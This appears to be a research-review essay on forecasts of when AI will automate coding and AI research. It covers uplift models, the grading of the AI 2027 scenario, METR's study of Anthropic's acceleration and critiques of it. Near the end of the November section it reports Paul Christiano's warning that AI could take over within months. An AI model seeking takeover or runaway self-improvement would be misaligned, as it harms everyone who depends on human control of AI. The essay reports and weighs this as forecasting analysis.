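The required uplift matters much less. The full AI Futures Model puts it at 32 in the median case, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the model ignores the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently. Raising it back to 32 adds only 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's great advantage over time horizons. Its weak point is its sensitivity to the estimate of today's uplift. At a 5-month doubling time, the difference between an uplift of 1.2 and one of 4 shifts the forecast by almost 20 months.

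Both of those figures are plausible. A METR experiment found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 as a judgement between the two, also taking into account Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

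There are good reasons to discount the survey. METR (2026) reports that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. When METR later surveyed several groups about how much AI had changed the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers. METR suspects that the staff had the earlier findings in mind.

Other ways of measuring uplift have not settled the question. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff working with Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. These estimates cover only tasks for which the staff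 chose to use Claude Code, so they don't measure the speed-up across all their work.

In July, METR (2026) started from the quantity of code instead. If researchers produce M times as much code as before, spend a share β of their time on coding, and get no faster at anything else, their overall uplift in a simple economic model is:

U = M^β

Anthropic's output of code had grown about eightfold. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. It is 1.9 if coding takes 30% and 4.3 if it takes 70%. The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times as much code is worth far less. METR's 2.8 is an estimate for researchers, not just for coding, so Greenblatt's 1.7 is the fairer comparison. Both are careful estimates of roughly the same quantity,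 but an uplift of 1 means no change, so the estimated gains are 1.8 and 0.7, which differ by a factor of more than two.

The paper's answer to the worry about survey bias is that if Anthropic's employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the level is wrong but the doubling time may still be right. That holds if the exaggeration multiplies uplift minus one by a constant. But the two surveys behind the trend differed. The first figure, 1.25, was a median among staff whom Anthropic had selected for being heavy users of Claude Code, and the second, 4, was a geometric mean. Small errors also matter a great deal when uplift is close to one. The doubling time of uplift minus one between the surveys would be 1.4 months if the first figure should have been 1.1, and 2.7 months if it should have been 1.5.

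### When would a company give up its programmers?

A reader of the August post asked why any speed-up, however large, should make a company willing to dismiss all its programmers. If AI can do nothing without a human, a company with no programmers would get no code written. The simple method doesn't account for this. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's coding instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The work takes a twentieth of the time, so the uplift is 20, which meets Kokotajlo's requirement. But the company still needs its programmers to do the last 5%.

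The full AI Futures Model is meant to address this by representing how difficult coding tasks are and how many of them AI can do at each level of capability. Present uplift determines the model's estimate of how much AI can do now. The growth rate of uplift indicates how close together the remaining tasks are in difficulty. If uplift is rising fast, a small gain in capability must be bringing many new tasks within reach, so the level at which AI can do all of them is probably not far away. The model derives the date of the Automated Coder from that level instead of assuming a required uplift.

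This still relies on an assumption about the last few tasks. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the authors set its ceiling above 100% so that AI eventually does everything. They consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic because people would then always be better at some important tasks. They are probably right that people won't always be better, but today's uplift trend contains little information about whether the last tasks will take AI months or years.

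Halstead suggested that the trend could slow if AI's honesty about its work and its judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill, because programmers need all three. He noted that shortfalls in honesty and judgement have already reduced uplift, so the past trend partly reflects them, but they could become more important later.

The full model also includes AI's help with research and slower growth in computing power and staff. Kokotajlo's three numbers alone give May 2028, and his final median was half a year earlier.

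### Grading the scenario

The fourth source of evidence is *AI 2027* itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe a simple procedure. A forecaster writes a detailed story about the future, waits, and checks whether events are following it. If they are, the forecaster works out how fast events are moving compared with the story, then stretches or compresses the rest of it to match. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

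In February 2026, the authors put the overall pace at about 65%. The individual results varied widely.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
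| Growth of the 80% time horizon | A typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story | 1.04 times as fast |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably little larger than in February 2025 |

The time horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as in the flawed graph published with the scenario. The choice of comparison alone changed this measure from slightly ahead of schedule to a third behind.

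The choice of average also affected the grade. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, and most of those were close to schedule. The mean pace across all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. The authors instead averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the details. They argued that computing power was not the main uncertainty, since they most wanted to know how capable AI becomes with a given amount of it. This reason is sensible, and the method gave their own scenario a lower grade.

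By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, again depending on which measures and which average it used. New data explains some of the rise, but the group had also stopped grading its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the disappointing SWE-bench result, and its old predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping the first set probably raised the average and dropping the second probably lowered it, so the difference between February's 65% and August's figures doesn't reliably measure how much AI had sped up.

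To turn a pace into a date, the authors used this calculation:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace

The starting point, 2025.25, is the beginning of April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April. The authors took the scenario's Automated Coder to arrive at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the starting point. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 1.75 years become 2.33, so the date becomes 2027.58, or about the beginning of August 2027. The authors rounded this to mid-2027.

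| Pace | Date for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

August's mid-2027 date assumes that the pace stays the same for the rest of the scenario, which is a large assumption because most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes at the end. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was more careful. A pace of 65% put full coding automation in late 2027, but the paper moved the date to mid-2028 to allow for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. An allowance of similar size would move August's date to early 2028.

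### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, who writes about the future of AI, argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and other things besides AI's ability to do useful work in the real world. Newman thought the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, where the authors had scored the pace at only 17%.

If the 17% meant what it seems to mean, the calculation that gives mid-2027 at a pace of 75% would give mid-2035, eight years later.

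AI Futures Project explained that the scenario had started from too high an estimate of uplift. The team wrote it before METR published its study showing that AI could slow experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the team thought uplift had only just reached the level it had assumed for the start of the year. The team also told Newman in reply that uplift had been rising about as steeply as expected, but from a lower level.

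Suppose, for example, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35 (these numbers are invented). Uplift gained 0.3 in both cases. But a grader who measures progress from the scenario's starting level of 1.3 would count only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, which is a pace of 17%. Actual uplift is staying ten months behind the scenario, whereas at a true pace of 17% it would fall further behind every month.

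The reply is convincing about the 17%, but it doesn't fully answer Newman, because a lower starting level still means a real delay. Nobody measured uplift well enough in 2025 to show that it was rising as steeply as the scenario required. AI Futures Project said it was very unsure of the level and wanted better estimates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also pointed to revenue, which by the time of Newman's post was further ahead of the scenario's predictions. They thought it was closely related to what AI can do in the real world, since customers pay for results. Newman agreed that revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it was low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody knows how much revenue a given level of capability should produce. The revenue method also relies on a guess about this.

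In November, Naam supported Newman's side of the argument with figures on the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success. The lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google had recorded on work inside their own companies.

Some of the graded measures had even less to do with capability. The scenario's largest error in August was about how much attention the public would give AI. That survey result doesn't affect how capable AI is, so the prediction arguably didn't belong in a calculation of when an Automated Coder will arrive. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and given an earlier date. Newman was therefore right to criticise the choice of measures, but correcting it would not always lead to longer timelines.

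### How much is agreement worth?

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue had given "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without calculating what results they would give, so he thought the agreement was some reason for extra confidence. He also noticed that the grading gave similar dates, mid-2027 at a pace of 75% or early 2028 at 60%. He took the model's forecast, moved it one month earlier because of the grading, and made it slightly more confident because the methods agreed.

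How much more confident he should have been depends on whether the methods are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If n estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose each of the three methods has a standard deviation of 18 months.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average |
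|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 months |
| 0.5 | 14.7 months |
| 0.8 | 16.8 months |
| 1 | 18 months |

Combining three methods cuts the uncertainty by more than 40% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, the uncertainty would stay at or above 16.1 months no matter how many methods were combined.

The correlation is probably high. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three methods, so if he tends to expect AI to improve too quickly, that will affect all of them. His doubling time was 4 months for time horizons in April and 5 months for uplift. The growth rates used for revenue imply a doubling every 4.3 to 5.2 months. These numbers come from different data, but in each case someone had to decide how much of the recent speed-up would last.

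He also already had a date in mind from April, and someone who has spent years forecasting AI can roughly guess which parameters lead to which dates without calculating them. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the authors might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and wrote that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before he settled his uplift parameters.

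The grading adds little independent information. Its measures include the time horizon, revenue and uplift, so a good year for AI would raise the pace and also bring the other three dates forward. If the grading is treated as a fourth estimate with the same standard deviation and the same correlation of 0.8, it reduces the error only from 16.8 months to 16.6.

A forecaster can't tell how independent the methods are from the fact that they agreed. Three estimates with independent errors of 8 months would typically lie about as far apart as three estimates with errors of 18 months and a correlation of 0.8. But their average would typically be off by less than 5 months in the first case and by almost 17 in the second. A forecaster who sees three similar dates therefore has to judge which case is more likely from how people produced the estimates.

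The model's forecast does not narrow when its three methods agree. Each forecaster weights the methods, and the model combines them as a weighted mixture, as an outsider might pool several people's forecasts. If all three methods have the same mean and a standard deviation of 18 months, the combined forecast also has a standard deviation of 18 months. If the means are spaced six months apart and the weights are equal, the combined standard deviation rises to 18.7 months.

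Averaging treats the methods as noisy measurements of a single date, so their errors partly cancel, while a mixture treats them as rival forecasts, any one of which might be the one to trust. If the methods share most of their errors, the mixture's spread of 18 months is more accurate than the 10.4 months you get by averaging and assuming the errors are independent.

Adding a new method can narrow a mixture of forecasts if the new method is more precise than the old one. If the time-horizon method had a standard deviation of 36 months, the uplift method had one of 18, and both had the same mean, weighting them equally would reduce the forecast's standard deviation from 36 months to 28.5. The improvement in evidence that the authors claim may come partly from this effect, since they were less unsure about the uplift an Automated Coder needs than about the time horizon. That gain depends on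 the uplift method being precise, which is doubtful while estimates of present uplift range from 1.2 to 4.

So Kokotajlo had to use his judgement to add the confidence that came from agreement between methods, after the model had run. A slight increase was reasonable, because even highly correlated methods reduce the error a little. Anything close to the two-fifths that independent methods would justify would have been too much. Halstead looked at the output of the same kind of model, judged it overconfident, and made his own forecast wider.

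Evidence from other people, about a different skill, would have been more useful than another extrapolation by the same forecasters. Halstead mentioned one early example, preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead took this as a reason to expect an Automated Coder sooner, because it suggested that human-level coding was also closer. The forecasters were not yet using research taste to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, so the result did not just repeat the same three trends.

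Most importantly, the three methods all used the AI Futures Model. They set the capability required for an Automated Coder differently, but used the same equations for how fast AI would reach it and how much AI would speed up research along the way. They could therefore agree even if those equations were wrong. Within three months, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's August model.

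## Why did several forecasts move to 2027 in November 2026?

The factor of 1.7 that Kokotajlo's model had not predicted came from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and gave METR's study as the largest reason. Other people who read the study changed their forecasts less, or changed them and later doubted the change.

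### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

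METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic would now need, under each estimate, to make what used to be two years of progress.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Time for two years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
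| Main analysis | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 16 to 9 months |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 22 to 8 months |
| Including every developer's models | 1.4 | 17 months |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of analysis. That choice matters most at the low end, where a factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

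METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, so some of the apparent acceleration would come from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that things other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

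The reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping information from rival developers. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. An outsider who accepts the 80% is therefore relying more on METR's judgement than on its evidence. There is some reason to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion wasn't simply what it had believed all along.

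Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup was also close to two. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

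The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. All these numbers come from the same company's data, so they support one another less than separate measurements would.

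### A jump or a steeper slope

A single strong model can make a whole trend look steeper, as with Mythos Preview in the August forecasts. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. METR's graph also included unreleased models, and a one-off jump alone doesn't fit the data once those are added.

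A jump combined with a steeper slope does fit the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping with research raised that to 1.69. At 1.63, two years of progress at the old rate would take 15 months instead of 13, so the jump makes little difference to the date of a milestone this close. It matters more for later milestones, because a jump happens only once.

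dprkay's own guess was that progress had run at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had reached 2 only recently. That would be a more worrying pattern than a steady 1.9, since the pace would still be rising. But the data are thin enough that dprkay also listed pure noise among the possibilities, along with a tendency for benchmark scores to form straight lines because people design new tests around what current models can do.

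Hiring could also explain some of the change. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, one calling it the biggest factor and the other calling it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### How the study became a date

Lifland and colleagues needed to separate AI's contribution to the speedup from other causes. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, so AI's help alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Other inputs within METR's range give very different results.

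| Overall acceleration | If AI causes half of the increase | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Each simulated run of the AI Futures Model includes an estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which that estimate matched METR's, and recorded when those runs reached a SAR. They did not change the model's equations or the ranges of its parameters.

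The median among the surviving runs was February 2027, three months after the update appeared. It was this early partly because AI in the surviving runs tends to have good research taste already. In the median case, AI in September 2026 matched a median human researcher. In these runs, AI can also speed up research further as it improves.

A second filter also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and were climbing faster. In a run that went from 1.2 to 1.7, AI's extra contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every three and a half months. If a run had been at 1.1 in May, AI's extra contribution would have doubled about every two months.

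Filtering is a crude form of Bayesian updating that discards every run that doesn't match the evidence. This is reasonable when the evidence is precise, but METR's estimate of 1.7 is not. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60% chance that the true speed-up is about 1.2, a 36% chance that it is about 1.45 and a 4% chance that it is 1.7 or more. The probability of a study like METR's reporting 1.7 might be 10%, 30% and 40% in these cases, respectively. After reading the study, the forecaster should update the probabilities of the three cases to 33%, 59% and 9%, and conclude that the study probably overestimated the speed-up. Filtering would have discarded the first two cases.

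Those numbers depend on trusting the model, and a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is a reason to trust it less. Suppose the forecaster was 90% sure of the model beforehand, and thought that if the model was wrong there was a 30% chance of a speed-up this large. If the speed-up is real, confidence in the model should fall to about 55%. The paper describes its search for mistakes in the parameters and equations as highly preliminary, and reaches no firm conclusions. The filtered model's date of February 2027 depends on equations that had just failed to predict the present, which is a good reason not to take the date literally.

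The authors did not rely on it alone. They also used several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
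| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method may be the most persuasive, because it needs no further acceleration. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, the method gives a SAR by the end of 2027. Including uncertainty about the parameters changes the date by only two months. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if better software alone can sustain an explosion in AI capabilities, which is a large part of the disagreement.

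The two dates for uplift per ECI point come from different assumptions about the recent past. The date is December 2027 if we trust what staff report about their own uplift, and July 2027 if we assume that AI provided no meaningful automation a year ago. Counterintuitively, the lower estimate of past uplift gives the earlier date, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months.

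Apart from the filtered model, the methods mostly leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so they could underestimate the pace of AI progress. Exaggerated self-reports of uplift could make them overestimate it. As with the three methods in August, their agreement deserves only modest weight, since most use data from Anthropic and two use the same staff reports.

The 1.7 figure also meant that reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February the forecasters had scored AI's contribution to research at only 17% of the scenario's pace. Some of the change since then is probably because nobody had measured that contribution well.

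### How far the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts allow the best comparison because he had also forecast the same milestone in August, when he gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. His median was therefore the end of 2028. In November, he and his co-authors thought a SAR would "likely" arrive in 2027. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, his median moved between one and two years earlier in less than three months.

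Lifland's forecast moved further. His August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. His median for a SAR can hardly have been earlier, since a SAR has to be good at choosing what to research as well as at coding. That median must therefore have moved by at least two years. Because the evidence moved the later forecast more, it reduced the disagreement between the two men. Their medians for a SAR were at least a year apart in August, and by November both fell in the same calendar year.

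Kokotajlo's own uncertainty also shrank, at least on the early side. In August, the first half of his probability was spread over more than 28 months, from mid-August to the end of 2028. By November, more than half of his probability was in the 14 months to the end of 2027. But a forecaster can give a SAR in 2027 a probability of 55% and still have a very long right tail.

If 2026 ends without the milestone, the hypothetical forecaster introduced at the start gives it a 17% chance of arriving in 2027. Suppose a study like METR's then raises that chance to 55% without changing the chances of later dates relative to one another.

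| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | July 2027 | End of 2030 | Spring 2047 | 20 years |
| After it | March 2027 | November 2027 | Summer 2038 | 11 years |

The evidence moves the median three years earlier and shrinks the gap by more than two-fifths, so it both shifts and narrows the forecast. The gap is still wide at eleven years, and this forecaster sees a one in ten chance that the milestone won't come before 2038. To move this far, the forecaster must think the study's findings are nearly six times as likely if the milestone comes in 2027 as they are if it comes later or never.

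The authors disagreed more about TED-AI, giving probabilities from 35% to 65% that it would arrive before 2028. The highest was above the 50% that Kokotajlo had given in August for a SAR, even though a SAR is an easier milestone and his forecast allowed one more year to reach it.

On 18 November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". This is close to the AI Futures Project's view, although the two fall on opposite sides of 50%, because 45% and 55%, for example, are nearly the same forecast. In the hypothetical case, a forecaster who ended at 45% would have treated the study as about four times as probable if the milestone comes in 2027 as if it does not, rather than six times. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers went at full speed and had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

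Mowshowitz had made most of this update earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and people at the AI companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's estimate was therefore much bigger news to Greenblatt than to Mowshowitz, though both ended up taking a SAR in the near future seriously.

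Some forecasts went further than the AI Futures Project's. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. This forecast is about a possible consequence, so it can't be compared with a median for a SAR.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the company's researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

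Better methods are only one source of growth in effective compute, and more training compute is the other. If training compute keeps growing as before, methods have to provide the whole increase. Write A for the acceleration of overall progress and s for the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. Methods must then improve faster by a factor of:

m = 1 + (A − 1) ÷ s

To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast if they accounted for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3, which widens to 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

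Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, and gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so quadrupling either one alone doubles the rate at which methods improve. The labour uplift is therefore m squared, or 4 to 9. The table uses the first of the two assumptions, that methods accounted for half of earlier progress.

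| Overall speed-up due to AI | How much faster methods improve | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The first row shows the difference between two figures of 1.7 that are easy to confuse. In August, Kokotajlo took into account Greenblatt's estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress by about 15%. The November figure is a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress, which requires researchers to be nearly six times as productive.

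The second row starts from the acceleration of 1.4 that METR found across all developers, with 80% of the increase due to AI. It requires an uplift of 2.7, close to the 2.8 that METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated in July from how much code Anthropic was producing, in an analysis that some of his colleagues disputed. So a reader who prefers the lower estimate of acceleration only needs to believe in an uplift that people were already discussing in the summer.

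Cotra's last step raises the required uplift further, because faster research runs into diminishing returns sooner. Hiring used to grow fast enough to offset them, but it hasn't sped up along with research. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift needed is about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

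Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and can read, think and type throughout. This is usually a bigger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same uplift by hiring any number of people.

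In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its internal models made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to 10. The match is weaker support than it looks, because small changes to the formula change its answer a lot. The uplift of 9 in the table's last row falls to about 6 if labour accounts for 60% of research output and compute for 40%, and rises to nearly 16 if those shares are swapped.

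Cotra says that if the acceleration continues to build on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on AI causing most of the speed-up, since hiring and extra computing power don't improve themselves in the same way.

### Would Anthropic trade away 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli (2026) attacks that assumption in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with it over the next two weeks.

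One objection is that Cotra's calculation assumes computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli thinks the old trend is very unlikely to have continued, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas.

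To estimate the effect, Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model from an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In that model, doubling experimental compute from its trend level, with nothing else changed, would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The effect on Cotra's calculation is larger because the equal-weights formula multiplies labour by experimental compute, so doubling the compute halves the required labour uplift, from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

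This is a strong objection to the published argument. It may have less force against METR's own conclusion, because the people who guessed 80% had seen material that Anthropic redacted, some of which may have dealt with experiments. And if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still partly the cause. But whether AI contributed directly or by prompting that purchase matters for a forecast. A company can double its experimental compute relative to the trend once or twice, but each doubling requires more chips, which AI researchers can't yet supply.

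Tadepalli's other main objection is that the uplift itself is unbelievable. In Greenblatt's model, researchers would have to work about 7 times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic would then rather fire 98% of its researchers, or give up 91% of its experimental compute, than go without frontier AI. The 98% figure makes sense if a team has to be 49 times as large to match one whose members work 7 times as fast, because one researcher in 49 with AI would then accomplish as much as all 49 without it.

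Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade. Cotra accepts something very similar, and has said that no amount of hiring could have matched the speed-up. They agree on what the formula implies but disagree about whether the implication is true of Anthropic or a sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the real effect to be only a little higher.

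The survey has weaknesses too. It measures the gain since GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than the gain over working without AI. This is roughly the right comparison for explaining an acceleration that began around then, but it leaves out any help earlier models were already giving. The survey also describes a different company, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade away their colleagues. Even so, a question about what someone would give up is harder to answer carelessly than Anthropic's polls, in which staff reported their speed-up by reacting to a Slack message with an emoji.

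Tadepalli gives an example of how a sincere answer can mislead. Writing a review of METR's report took eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a full working week without it, a fivefold speed-up. But that was one burst of work that suited AI unusually well. The wording may also affect answers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent gain of 1,100%.

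If both objections are right, progress at Anthropic may still have accelerated, but AI explains less of the acceleration, so there is less reason to expect it to be self-reinforcing. If experimental compute and AI matter about equally, as Tadepalli expects, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.45. Tadepalli also doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce TED-AI, which METR did not study.

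### Google DeepMind's steady line

A speed-up this large does not appear to be happening at every leading company. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

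Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Yet DeepMind's public models have caught up with its rivals' over the past six months. If AI's help with research were now decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This suggests that AI's help is not yet decisive, but Tadepalli acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may be holding back stronger models than the ones they sell.

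Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or "a major factor" may describe something too small to change the index's trend. The interview included no figure to compare with METR's. The October report is the better evidence for the period it covers, because it included measurements and attributed less to AI than a company promoting its products might have liked.

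METR could be right about Anthropic and DeepMind right about itself. Anthropic may have had better internal models or used them more effectively, and METR's lower figure for all developers together is what one would expect if only some of them had sped up. In that case DeepMind's steady progress would hardly delay the forecast, because the first SAR arrives when the fastest company builds it. It would matter mainly as a reason to doubt that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, since AI also wrote most of DeepMind's code and DeepMind did not speed up.

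## How far apart are experts, superforecasters and prediction platforms, and are they converging?

The forecasters who moved to 2027 in November, and most of the people who argued with them, study AI progress closely and read one another's work. Larger and more varied groups mostly give later dates. Some have answered the same question more than once, so their answers can show whether opinions are converging.

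### One question, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

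The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first survey, in the summer of 2025, about AI's impact by 2040 rather than the date of a milestone. Panellists divide their probability across a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives average expected levels from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), counting only people who answered both times.

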